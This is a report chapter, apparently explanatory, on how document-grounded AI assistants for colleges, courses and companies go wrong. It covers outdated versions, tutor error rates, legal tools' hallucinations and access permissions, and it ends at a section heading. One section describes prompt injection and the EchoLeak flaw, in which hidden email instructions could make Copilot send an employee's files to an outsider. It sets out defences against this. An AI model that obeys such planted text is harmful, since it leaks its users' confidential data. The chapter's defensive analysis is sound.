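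A date filter did worse than no filter in a test closer to the college's situation. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyRAG*, generated 12,000 questions about amended laws, university rules, company policies and terms of service. Keyword search scored 0.209 on nDCG for the top five results, and removing documents whose effective dates didn't fit the question lowered this to 0.168. Their own method raised it to 0.282 by adding a score for whether the relevant date falls within the period when a clause applies. Even a filter given the correct dates reached only 0.332, so getting the dates right solved only part of the problem.

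The two studies are less contradictory than they seem. A software version has a clear label that users can name in a question, but an amended policy may take effect months after its publication date or leave the old rule in place for some people. In one of Nam and colleagues' examples, students who enrolled before 2021 follow the old graduation rules. The study's questions were machine-generated and in Korean, but exceptions like this are also common in staff policies.

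### Which passage the model follows

Even when the current rule reaches the model, other passages can outweigh it. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested 13 models with invented facts from conflicting sources. The models consistently preferred more credible types of source, but repeating a claim could reverse that preference. At the college, the handbook, the induction slides and an old newsletter may all give 12 weeks, while only the amendment gives 16. Overlapping chunks could make this worse by giving the model the same table row twice.

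Training can also lead a model to favour the old figure. Earlier studies cited in *Whose Facts Win?* found that models favour passages that match what they learned in training. A model answering from an American college's documents could therefore choose "12 weeks", the length of unpaid leave in federal law, over the college's own 16. This is an inference from those studies, and the open models tested by Abbas and colleagues usually followed the supplied text.

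The opposite error is to trust a document too much. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) notes that models can use retrieved evidence too little or too much. If a handbook lists 120 weeks of leave because of a typo, an assistant that always follows its documents will repeat the figure. The best reply would give the figure, cite the page and say that it is probably a mistake.

### Dates, deletion and instructions

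Deleting superseded documents is the most reliable remedy, because the search can then no longer return them. The college should remove the 2019 memo. It can't delete the handbook, which still contains hundreds of valid rules, but it can change the table to 16 weeks and then delete the amendment. With the rule in one document, the search also no longer has to find two passages at once.

Deleting an old document can remove a rule that still applies to some people. The consolidated handbook could preserve the rule with a sentence such as "Leave that began before 1 January 2026 remains at 12 weeks." If staff need to look up past policies, a separate assistant for the archive is safer than mixing old and new versions. Developers using OpenAI's older tools could either remove a file from one library or delete the file itself, which removed it from every assistant in the organisation.

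Where several versions must stay, each important passage needs its own date and status, because a chunk retrieved from page 90 won't include a label from the cover page. A note such as "In force since 1 January 2026; replaces the 12 weeks in section 14.2" gives the model a basis for choosing between versions. "Updated 2026" is less useful because it could refer to a correction elsewhere in the document. Developers can store the status as a label and exclude superseded files before the search, but Nam and colleagues' results suggest doing this only where no exceptions remain in force.

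An instruction to report disagreement is worth adding, for example: "If passages give different figures for the same group, list each with its document and date. Prefer the newer one only if it states that it replaces the older." The second sentence is meant to keep the assistant from choosing the committee minutes' figure of 18 weeks just because the minutes are newer. But the instruction can't help when the search returns only one side of the conflict, and the assistant may not follow it. Gemini File Search answered nearly every unanswerable question despite an instruction to decline. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports the same weakness in small models.

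## Course assistants in schools and universities

A teacher who uploads lecture notes, readings and past exams is building the same kind of assistant as the college's leave adviser. But students are less able to judge its answers than employees, who know roughly what a leave policy looks like. A student is usually asking because the subject is new.

Suppose the college also teaches introductory statistics. For the first five weeks, students treat every set of numbers as complete and calculate the variance, a measure of spread, by dividing by the number of values, n. In week 6 the course introduces samples, and students divide by n − 1 from then on. A student in week 3 asks the assistant for the variance of 2, 4 and 6. The squared distances from the mean add up to 8, so the correct answer at that point in the course is 8 ÷ 3 = 2.67. If the assistant finds the week 6 notes, it will answer 8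 ÷ 2 = 4 and cite a real page, but the student will lose a mark.

A course assistant is reliable only if its answers agree with the definitions and methods taught in the course, its uploaded documents cover the syllabus, and students have a fair chance of noticing its mistakes.

Limiting each search to part of the course can improve agreement. CourseChat, the campus system in *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), has module filters that limit which teaching materials it can use to support an answer.

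A teacher can check that the library covers the syllabus by writing the name of the file that teaches each topic next to it. If the teacher explained confidence intervals only on a whiteboard, no file will cover them, and the assistant may draw on its training and explain them in notation the course doesn't use. Students can also build their own libraries. In April, Google (2026) announced that students could create personal notebooks in Google Classroom with up to 50 sources each. If a student leaves out a week's slides, the teacher may never notice the gap.

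The seriousness of an error has little to do with how noticeable it is. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined feedback that a language model wrote on statistics exams. On a question about owning dogs or cats, the model invented birds and fish, which any student would spot. In other feedback, it explained when to use two measures of correlation but didn't mention that one of them, Spearman's, also suits ranked data. An ordinary accuracy score could count each as one error, even though only the second would teach a student something wrong.

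### How often the answers are right

Older studies of course assistants report fairly high accuracy. Németh, Tátrai and colleagues (2024) had instructors grade the answers of a tutor that used retrieval, and the instructors judged 76 per cent fully correct, 17 per cent mostly correct and 6 per cent misleading. *Integrating AI Tutors in a Programming Course* (2024) reports that 93.5 per cent of another system's answers were good, meaning that they correctly and effectively addressed the student's question. The difference may be due to the subjects or the grading standards as much as to the systems.

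The best recent evidence comes from *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which covers many courses. It collected 900 conversations between users, mostly college students, and 35 chatbots that educators had set up. Thirty-two of the chatbots had at least one attached file, such as a syllabus, rubric or textbook. A language model checked each conversation for 29 kinds of failure and found incorrect content in 10.1 per cent of the conversations. Since a typical conversation included three messages from the user, the rate per answer was probably lower.

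That figure may still be too low. The model judged conversations only against the educator's written instructions and the visible chat, so it could have accepted an answer that contradicted an attached reading. It agreed well with people on a sample of 45 conversations, but only four or five of those would have contained incorrect content if the overall rate held there. The five busiest chatbots supplied 56 per cent of the conversations, so the results are weak evidence about a typical course.

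The chatbots skipped a step that the educator required, such as an opening question or a closing summary, in 53.8 per cent of conversations. This was far more common than getting facts wrong. In 16.6 per cent of conversations, they did something the instructions explicitly prohibited. A teacher who tests only whether answers are correct would miss most of these failures.

Liu and colleagues then added several instructions to ten of the chatbots and had 200 college students try either the original or the altered version. One instruction was to separate what the model could see in the materials from general knowledge and from claims about a source that it couldn't verify. Incorrect content appeared in 10.3 per cent of conversations with the original versions and 2.1 per cent with the altered ones. Because the researchers tested the instructions together and gave the chatbots only the names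 of their files, not the contents, the result doesn't show how well that one instruction works with a real library, but it is easy to try.

### Whether students notice mistakes

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) planted errors in a chatbot that taught introductory statistics. The 177 participants could use an online textbook and search engines, and earned a small bonus for reporting problems. According to Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a news release from Li's university, participants had only about a 15 per cent chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25 to 30 per cent of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 per cent for those who didn't.

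The researchers chose errors relevant to the topics being practised, so the experiment measured how much damage an error can do but not how often errors occur. Some participants missed errors because they checked an answer only when it conflicted with what they already knew, which doesn't work for someone who knows little about the topic or has learned it wrong. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better. People with less experience of chatbots and people who weren't native English speakers reported fewer errors.

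Even students who are looking for mistakes can miss them. In *VArsity* (2025), 30 power engineering students had to find three errors in ChatGPT's solution to a problem. Eleven found all three and seven found none. One student solved the problem independently, got the same wrong answer as ChatGPT, and didn't know how to continue.

Hagar and colleagues found unsupported statements in 2 of NotebookLM's 15 answers. The University of Virginia's *NotebookLM* page therefore overstates when it tells staff that the tool's design prevents the hallucinations common in general AI tools. The page also says that the tool has "inline citations to verify every claim." These citations make checking easier, but Li's participants missed most errors even with a textbook available. Asking the assistant "Are you sure?" is no substitute for checking, because a model may abandon a correct answer when a user objects.

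Changing how the chatbot writes helps somewhat. A follow-up study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), found that shorter answers made errors of logic easier to detect. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. If every answer carries a warning, learners can't tell from it which ones to check. Li suggests that students use chatbots only after their first encounter with a concept, for example when revising for a test.

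The other approach is to have someone who knows the subject check the material before students see it. *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) studies an economics course whose lecturer used NotebookLM to make podcasts, question-and-answer lists, and study guides from the slides and readings. A teaching assistant checked that definitions matched the slides, that models and diagrams used the course's terms, and that the documents supported the quiz answers. The teaching assistant estimated that each week's set took about 30 minutes to produce and check. This works for material prepared in advance, but nobody can check answers in a live chat before the student reads them.

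### Satisfaction and learning

Many studies of course assistants measure only what people think of them. Gray and Hobbs (2026), in *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support*, used questionnaires and interviews to evaluate Beacon, which answers programming students' questions from approved teaching materials. Students trusted it more than unrestricted chatbots and valued being able to ask in private. Privacy can help students who are too anxious to approach a lecturer, but these findings don't show that Beacon's answers were right or that anyone learned more. *AI Slop or AI-enhancement?* (2026) also reports only perceptions, in this case of NotebookLM materials given to 106 students of academic English, as does *Medical Students’ Perceptions of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Large Language Models*.

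Students' own reports may not be reliable evidence of a course assistant's accuracy. In *From Passive Watching to Active Learning* (2024), most users of a lecture-video assistant reported no wrong answers. The researchers doubted these reports because the material was new to the users, and had experts check the answers.

Two studies of custom GPTs measured students' performance. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) reports two randomised trials in a Chilean econometrics course. In *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students* (Roark, Choi and colleagues, 2026), each student prepared one case with a GPT and another without. The table also includes Dang and Nguyen's economics course, where students received the checked materials but didn't chat with the model.

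| Study | Students | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos, midterm | 303 | Emails encouraging use of the GPT, or no emails | No clear difference in marks |
| Gallegos, final exam | 289 | Emails on how to study with the GPT, or no emails | About 77% passed with emails, 65% without |
| Roark and colleagues | 44 | Custom GPT, or the usual books and notes | Discussion score 14.9 against 13.7 out of 16; no significant difference on later exam questions |
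| Dang and Nguyen | 170 | Half a course with checked materials, half without, over two years | Relative gain of 2.3 marks out of 50 |

Gallegos's results are the most useful to a teacher. One group of students received advice for the final exam: have the GPT act as a tutor, reason step by step, and set practice questions, and verify its answers. The advice raised grades by 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. Where the exam had both written and multiple-choice questions, the gain came from the written answers. Both groups could use the GPT, so the trial measures the effect of the advice rather than access to the GPT. Some of the advice may have improved students' studying in general.

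The midterm result doesn't rule out a benefit from the GPT. The emails raised the share of students who used it by only 11 percentage points, from about half. The uncertainty range for the estimate, roughly −0.17 to +0.28 standard deviations, also includes the gain on the final exam.

In the pathology trial, Roark and colleagues' GPT led students through each case in stages that matched the form staff used to grade their preparation. This match may partly explain why students scored higher on that form with the GPT (10.3 out of 12) than without it (9.4). The discussion score is better evidence because the graders didn't know who had used the GPT. But on a quiz a few days later, students scored 1.8 out of 2 with the GPT and 1.9 without it, although 70 per cent of them said it had improved their understanding of the concepts.

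Dang and Nguyen's study provides only weak evidence of an average gain. Marks rose by just 0.7 in the half of the course with the new materials and fell by 1.6 in the other half, perhaps because students shifted revision time away from it. Weaker students seem to have benefited most. The share scoring below 60 per cent fell from 23.5 to 10.6 per cent in the half with the materials and rose from 7.1 to 18.8 per cent in the other. The study can't separate the effect of checking from the effect of having more to study.

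Neither Gallegos nor Roark and colleagues systematically measured how often the GPTs' answers were right, so no one can tell from these trials how much accuracy contributed to learning. All three studies took place in universities, so their results may not apply to younger pupils.

### Equations, diagrams and nearly empty slides

Course materials are often harder to search than policies because much of their meaning isn't in sentences. In a PDF, the bar of a fraction may be just a drawn line, so the variance formula in a course's week 2 notes can lose its division sign and reach the model as "Σ(x − x)2 n". A capable model will probably recognise the formula and restore it from what it learned in training. The result looks correct, so nobody notices the damage. But the model may restore the more common version, which divides by n − 1, when the course divides by n. Such errors are most likely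 where the course departs from the usual textbook. Lecturers can prevent this by also stating the rule in words, such as "In weeks 1 to 5, divide the sum of squared deviations by n."

A slide may contain only a graph and the title "What went wrong here?" while the teacher explains it aloud. Speaker notes or a lecture transcript can supply the missing explanation. The University of Virginia lists YouTube videos among the sources NotebookLM accepts, so a teacher may be able to add the recording. Phrases like "this line is higher than that one" still need editing because they mean little without the graph.

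Some course systems leave out images. The first version of CourseGPT, described in *Revolutionizing Undergraduate Learning* (2024), did not handle drawings or graphics. For pathology, a visual subject, Roark and colleagues gave their GPTs written descriptions of the imaging. A teacher can do the same for the diagrams students ask about most.

When a derivation spans several slides, a search may return only the middle step. Arizona State University's course-bot builder has a setting to address this. ASU's *How to Use Knowledge Base (RAG)* explains that a bot can be set to retrieve the best chunk alone, that chunk with one neighbour on each side, or the whole document. The neighbour setting suits a three-slide derivation, and the whole document suits a short problem sheet.

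Text in scanned readings may be missing or misread, and citations may give the wrong page number. Page 3 of a scanned chapter could be page 147 of the book, so a student who looks up the citation in a printed copy won't find the passage. The library's electronic edition usually avoids both problems.

### Answer keys in the library

An assistant that can compare a student's answer with an uploaded solution is less likely to tell the student that a wrong answer is right. *NotebookLM as a Socratic physics tutor* (2025) suggests uploading a whole textbook with its solutions so that the assistant can generate more questions. Gallegos built the econometrics GPT from ten semesters of materials, including exams and their solutions.

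An uploaded answer key is a problem when students have yet to hand in the work it covers. If a student pastes in an assignment question, the search will probably return the key, because it repeats the question's wording. The model then has the answer in its context window, and only an instruction stops it from giving the student that answer. Liu and colleagues' chatbots broke explicit prohibitions in about one conversation in six, though not all of those prohibitions concerned answers.

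A model can reveal an answer without ever stating it. A student can ask "Is the variance above 3?" and then "Is it above 2.5?", and narrow it down in a few messages. The student can also keep submitting attempts until the assistant stops finding errors.

A teacher should therefore treat every file in a student-facing library as a file the students have. Hiding the answer key from students' accounts isn't enough if the assistant can still search it for them. Until the deadline passes, the key can stay in a separate assistant for teaching staff, and the student library can hold a page of hints, such as "Many students divide by n − 1 here. Ask which definition the course has taught so far." This helps the assistant recognise the common mistake without giving it the final number.

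### Whether to answer or make students work

Teachers disagree about whether an assistant should answer from the notes or withhold answers so that students think for themselves. The case for withholding answers rests on evidence that students can produce good work with AI while learning poorly. Dang and Nguyen cite an experiment in high-school mathematics in which unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised practice scores but harmed exam results once the researchers removed access. A tutor with safeguards largely avoided this harm. According to *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026), the OECD reported a similar pattern for general AI tools in 2026 and attributed it to reduced mental effort.

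Withholding answers can waste a student's time. Liu and colleagues found that chatbots gave the answer too early in 8.6 per cent of conversations and held back unhelpfully in 5.7 per cent, for instance by offering hint after hint about a definition the student only needed to look up. The rates varied widely between chatbots. One gave answers too early in about 54 per cent of its conversations, and another held back too much in 43 per cent.

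Correcting either excessive hinting or early answers can worsen the other. When Liu and colleagues added their instructions, excessive hinting fell from 17.5 to 0.8 per cent, while early answers rose from 6.0 to 9.8 per cent. Each group had about 100 conversations, so the rise in early answers could be chance, but one would expect a rise.

Teachers can resolve much of the disagreement by distinguishing between kinds of question. A student who asks when an assignment is due, or how the course defines variance, should get the answer and its source. A student practising a method should get help more gradually, because the effort is the point of the exercise. A teacher could write: "For definitions and course information, answer directly and cite the notes. For exercises, ask for the student's attempt first, then give one hint at a time. After two hints, show the method with different numbers."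 A student still stuck on the variance of 2, 4 and 6 after two hints would see a worked example for 1, 5 and 9, and would still have the original problem to solve.

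## Company knowledge bases

A workplace assistant can do harm even when its answer is correct. If the invented college adds its sickness records so that managers can plan cover, a correct answer shown to the wrong colleague reveals someone's illness. So a company also needs answers that come from the version of a document now in force and reach only people entitled to see it, and it needs someone responsible for the documents and for any mistakes. Outdated versions cause the same search errors in a company as in the college, but a company usually has many more places to search.

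### Why scattered files are harder than one handbook

Suppose a manager asks who approved the increase in leave from 12 weeks to 16. The amendment gives the figure but no names. The proposal may be in an email, the objections in a chat channel, and the decision in a meeting transcript where people call the increase "the family thing". No single passage answers the question, and the relevant passages have few words in common.

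*Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes HERB, a test for which Salesforce researchers simulated a software company with 530 employees and 39,190 items, mostly chat messages. To answer a question such as who reviewed a product plan, a system has to find the plan, collect feedback from chats and meetings, and match every reviewer's name to an employee number, although some employees share a name.

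The best ordinary search, a hybrid one, scored 20.6 out of 100. The best agent, which could search repeatedly and look up staff and customer records, scored 33.0. (The score averages ratings of written answers with a measure of how many of the right names or links came back, so it isn't the share of questions answered correctly.)

Most of the loss came from searching. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 76.6 when it was given everything about the relevant product, about 3 per cent of the collection, and 41.9 when it had to search that same material. In 50 runs the researchers examined, the GPT-4o agent tended to rely on the first result rather than look further. These models are now old, so the gap between the two scores matters more than the scores themselves.

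*EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, GPT-5.4, and about 500,000 generated documents from a fictional company. Nearly 80 per cent of the documents were chat and email, and 1 per cent were carefully kept wiki pages. Keyword search led to correct answers for 68.8 per cent of 500 questions, and embedding search for 51.4 per cent. An agent that explored the files with commands such as grep answered 60.6 per cent correctly, but could take up to ten minutes per question.

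Keyword search outperformed embedding search even on questions worded differently from the documents, by 44.8 to 32.8 per cent. The researchers suggest that this is because embedding models are trained mainly on public text, which rarely contains a company's project names and abbreviations. On the 20 questions that needed every relevant document, no method got more than 40 per cent right.

Company files also resemble one another. The average similarity between a document and its ten nearest neighbours was 0.83 in both the generated files and real ones from Onyx, the software company where most of the researchers work. For a collection of web documents, it was 0.69. Company files therefore contain more plausible wrong passages that a search could return.

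The two tests give different results for questions whose answers are missing from the files. The three methods in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* each recognised all 20 such questions. In HERB, hybrid search led to a correct refusal on 25 per cent of 699 unanswerable questions, and agents ranged from 6 to 64 per cent. Newer models may explain part of the difference. HERB's unanswerable questions also ask for information that the files contain only for other products, which makes a wrong answer easier to find.

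Sometimes no document states the answer. For example, one report may mention that an engineer worked on a module, and others may show that the module belongs to a project, but none of them names the engineer as part of the project. *ENTLORE* (Zheng, Wu and Liu, 2026) tested such cases with 907 questions about 2,341 anonymised and translated documents from a real company. The figures are the average percentages of correct answers for eight models.

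| How the model got its text | Answer in one document | Answer spread over several | Answer never stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 62.4 | 51.4 | 34.0 |
| Embedding search | 46.1 | 32.5 | 18.9 |
| Agent with embedding search | 48.5 | 35.6 | 13.5 |
| GraphRAG | 63.2 | 45.3 | 36.2 |
| Right documents supplied | 87.4 | 93.8 | 69.6 |

Even when given the right documents, the models failed on about 30 per cent of the questions whose answers were not directly stated. A new employee would have similar trouble until a colleague explained who works on what. A company can write that explanation down in a page that lists each project's other names, parts, department and current head.

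GraphRAG had a small lead on unstated answers, but its failures were much harder to notice. Among answers that scored zero, 6 per cent of GraphRAG's stated that the information was missing, compared with 53 per cent of those based on keyword search. The ranking is also tentative, because in a check with one model, keyword search's score differed by 28 points between the original Chinese files and the released version.

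### Commercial legal research tools

Editors at legal publishers do much of the document upkeep that other companies neglect, including flagging judgments that later courts have overturned. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two main American legal publishers, added AI assistants to their collections in 2023 and 2024 and advertised the assistants as avoiding hallucinations.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested that claim. The team, mostly from Stanford, publicly registered its 202 questions before the test so that nobody could suspect it of choosing ones the tools had failed. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on the date or the court, 30 asked for simple facts and 22 contained a false assumption.

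The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it included a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. A separate grader agreed with the original grades on 85 per cent of a sample of 48 answers. The results below come from the study's 2024 preprint.

| Tool | Tested in 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
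|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | March–April | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | May | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | March–April | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI all hallucinated less often than GPT-4 working without documents. But Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and their answers weren't significantly more trustworthy. Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate was similar to that of Lexis+ AI only because it so often gave incomplete answers. Nearly half of its complete answers contained hallucinations. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

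Lexis+ AI presented a rule from a California case as current law and cited the judgment that had overturned it, which is like answering "12 weeks" and citing the amendment. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a point from an overturned case with no citation at all. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out any case flagged as bad law. If so, readers get no link for the claims that most need checking.

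The first version of the Stanford study tested Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's main tool, because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) pointed out that the researchers had still quoted an executive's claim that the untested tool's hallucinations were "nearly zero". Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the tool had the highest hallucination rate of the three legal research tools.

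Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests, graded by lawyers, showed about 90 per cent accuracy, and that the study included kinds of questions its customers rarely or never ask. LexisNexis told the trade site Artificial Lawyer that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate (*Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, 2024). In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, the company said it promised genuine linked citations, not perfection.

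The objection about the questions is partly fair, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult ones and don't present their rates as an estimate for everyday work. But Thomson Reuters published its 90 per cent figure without the questions or graded answers, so outsiders can't check it. LexisNexis's promise is also narrower than it sounds, because a link can lead to a real case that contradicts the answer.

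A later test of different products had better results. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested three specialist tools and ChatGPT on 200 legal research questions in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The AI products scored 74 to 78 per cent overall, and lawyers working without AI scored 69 per cent. ChatGPT matched the specialist tools on accuracy, at 80 per cent, but scored 6 points lower on the quality of its sources. The participants scored an average of 14 points lower on questions involving the laws of more than one state or country.

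These percentages aren't comparable with the Stanford ones, because Vals AI gave partial credit and asked different questions. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. The leaders have since replaced the tools the Stanford team tested. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* dates LexisNexis's Protégé to January 2025 and Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel to August 2025, and neither test covers either product. A law firm choosing between them would have to run its own comparison.

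### Who keeps the documents current

Many assistants answer from a copy of a document, and that copy can become outdated. According to Google Cloud's undated *What is NotebookLM Enterprise?*, the company version of NotebookLM makes a static copy of each source when someone uploads it. If someone later corrects the original, the assistant will keep using the old text until someone replaces the source.

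Connected folders reduce this problem but don't remove it. In February 2026, Microsoft described a scheduled job in Copilot Studio that picks up changes and deletions in connected OneDrive and SharePoint files. Builders could not start it themselves. In a support thread opened by Wong (2025), *Issue Uploading Excel File from SharePoint to Copilot Studio Knowledge*, a Microsoft moderator warned that new or updated SharePoint files might not be fully indexed for hours. If the college announces its 16 weeks at nine in the morning, the first employees to ask may still be told 12 weeks.

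The person who changes a rule often doesn't know where its copies are. For example, someone in Human Resources might amend the leave policy, while the colleague in IT who runs the assistant has no reason to read the policy. Each document therefore needs a named owner who knows when the rule changes, and the assistant needs an owner who knows which copies it uses. A simple register can connect the two owners by listing each file, its owner, its next review date, the location of the original and the groups allowed to see it.

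After a document changes, its owner can ask the assistant a question affected by the change and announce the new rule once the answer is right. The register also helps when a product closes, as custom GPTs are about to, because it lists which files to move and who should check them. When an owner leaves the company, a manager has to reassign their documents, or the review dates will pass unnoticed.

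### Who may see which files

Some assistants check the permissions of the person asking. When an employee queries a Copilot Studio agent connected to SharePoint, the software uses that employee's own connection to check in SharePoint whether they can see the content. Microsoft stores the text and its index in Dataverse, but not the permissions, so a change in someone's permissions should take effect at the next question.

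An employee without access to a file gets the message "no results could be found". This protects the file, since even "You may not see the redundancy plan" would reveal that a plan exists. But the employee can't tell a forbidden document from a missing one, and may conclude that the college has no policy. The college could explain this on the assistant's welcome page and name someone to ask.

When a builder uploads files to a shared assistant, it answers from those copies for everyone who can use it, including people who don't have permission to open the originals. Microsoft allows builders to share uploaded knowledge even with people who haven't signed in. In NotebookLM Enterprise, anyone who receives a shared notebook can always see its sources, although builders can share only within the same Google Cloud project.

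An assistant may quote or summarise hidden files when a user asks, even if it has been told not to, just as it may with answer keys in a course library. It is safest to upload only what every user is allowed to read in full. The college could put its leave policy in an assistant for all staff, but individual leave records belong in a system that checks each person's access rights.

Filtering results by access rights works only if those rights are correct. A salary spreadsheet in a folder that someone accidentally opened to all staff may go unnoticed for years because nobody knows where to look. An assistant can find it as soon as somebody asks what the deans earn. Before connecting a folder, its owner should check who has access, starting with pay, health, disciplinary and legal files.

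Summaries prepared in advance, such as GraphRAG's, may reveal the contents of confidential documents to people who couldn't open the files. To prevent this, a company may have to build a separate index for each level of access or leave confidential files out.

### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives its builder's instructions and the retrieved passages as text in the same context window, so it can follow a sentence in a document as if it were an instruction. An attacker can exploit this by placing instructions in a file, web page or email that the assistant may later retrieve. Readers may never notice them, because the text a program extracts can include text that isn't visible on the page.

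In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot and named it EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, the instructions could make Copilot pass information from the employee's files to the outsider. The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers, so customers had nothing to install. It reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

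Permission checks would not have stopped this, because Copilot was using the permissions of an employee who was allowed to see the files. The danger came from combining private files, text from outsiders and a way to send information out. A company can reduce this danger by keeping outside emails and unvetted uploads out of the library, limiting who can add files, and requiring a person's approval before the assistant sends or changes anything. An attacker can do much less with a leave assistant that can only read approved policies and reply to the employee.

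### Who is responsible for a wrong answer

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known ruling on a chatbot's wrong policy statement. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline would not consider requests after travel.

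Moffatt bought two tickets, applied in time and didn't get the refund. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood the airline to be claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

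The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer a duty of care, did not take reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and caused a loss when Moffatt reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. It had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

The link to the correct page didn't protect Air Canada, because Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Companies should therefore not assume that adding citations to an assistant shifts the risk of wrong answers to customers.

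The case shows little about the reliability of assistants like those in this report. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so nobody established whether it used a language model, searched documents or returned prewritten text. The ruling is also less legally novel than its fame suggests. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, calls it "an incremental development" of earlier law on automated tools.

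The Air Canada ruling came from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions don't bind other courts, and it concerned a business and its customer. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without producing them, so a company with better evidence might defend itself more successfully. Whether an employee could recover money after relying on an assistant's wrong answer about leave would depend on employment law and the employee's contract.

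Unlike Air Canada, OpenAI won a later case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in a Georgia state court in May 2025. The defamation case was about a false statement ChatGPT had made about a radio host. The journalist who received the statement hadn't believed it, and OpenAI had warned users about errors. The college's position would be closer to Air Canada's, since it would be describing its own rules to people with good reason to believe it.

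Professionals who use an assistant remain responsible for their work. By October 2025, Vals AI had counted more than 370 reported cases worldwide in which court submissions prepared with AI contained invented citations or incorrect legal analysis. American lawyers have a professional duty to supervise work prepared with AI, whatever tool they use.

### Errors that a click would catch

Not every error does damage. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Mike Dahn (2024) of Thomson Reuters complained that people discuss AI errors without considering how much harm the errors do or how useful an answer with an error can still be. Thomson Reuters reports that customers valued its tool for saving hours even when they found inaccuracies. Magesh and colleagues reply, in effect, that a lawyer who checks every claim and citation loses much of the time saved, and that skipping the checks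 is a risk of unknown size.

Both points can be true, because the effort of checking depends on the task. Opening the source is enough when the user will do it, the error is visible there, and nothing irreversible happens first.

| Use | What a click on the source does | Tolerates an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a form or the right policy | Shows at once whether it is the right one | Yes |
| Drafting a reply that an expert will check | Lets the expert correct it before sending | Yes, if the expert knows the current rule |
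| Starting a piece of research | Leads to documents the researcher would read anyway | Yes |
| Telling an employee how much leave they have | May confirm an outdated figure | Only if someone confirms it before the employee acts |
| Stating that no rule forbids something | Can't show a document the search missed | No |
| Listing every contract with a certain clause | Confirms the contracts listed, not the ones left out | No |
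| Answering customers about refunds or prices | Comes too late if the customer has already paid | No |
| Answering from confidential files | Can't undo a disclosure | No |

Where errors are unacceptable, the company can change what the assistant does instead of asking people to check its answers more carefully. The college's assistant could find the leave policy and show the relevant passage, while the payroll system, which has each employee's contract and start date, calculates the entitlement. For refunds, the assistant could display a fixed paragraph approved by the policy's owner. These answers are less flexible, but one person can correct them everywhere at once.

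## Testing an assistant on its own library

Before a company lets an assistant answer staff questions about leave or refunds, it needs to know how often the answers are wrong. A benchmark score can't show this, because it measures a system on someone else's questions and documents. In *The RAT*, von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) ran the same systems on three sets of questions about Wikipedia. One system, the model Qwen3.5 with hybrid search, got 84 per cent right on true-or-false statements, 33 per cent on questions that needed two passages, and 27 per cent on questions people had typed into Google. Guessing is easier on the first set and the marking was stricter on the others, but a buyer who saw only one score would still have learned little about the other two.

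The kinds of error also change with the documents. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) attributed about 30 per cent of one system's errors on financial, legal and medical documents to bad chunking. They found no chunking errors on a collection of hand-selected, self-contained passages. A staff handbook full of footnotes is more like the financial, legal and medical documents.

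### Finding the stage that failed

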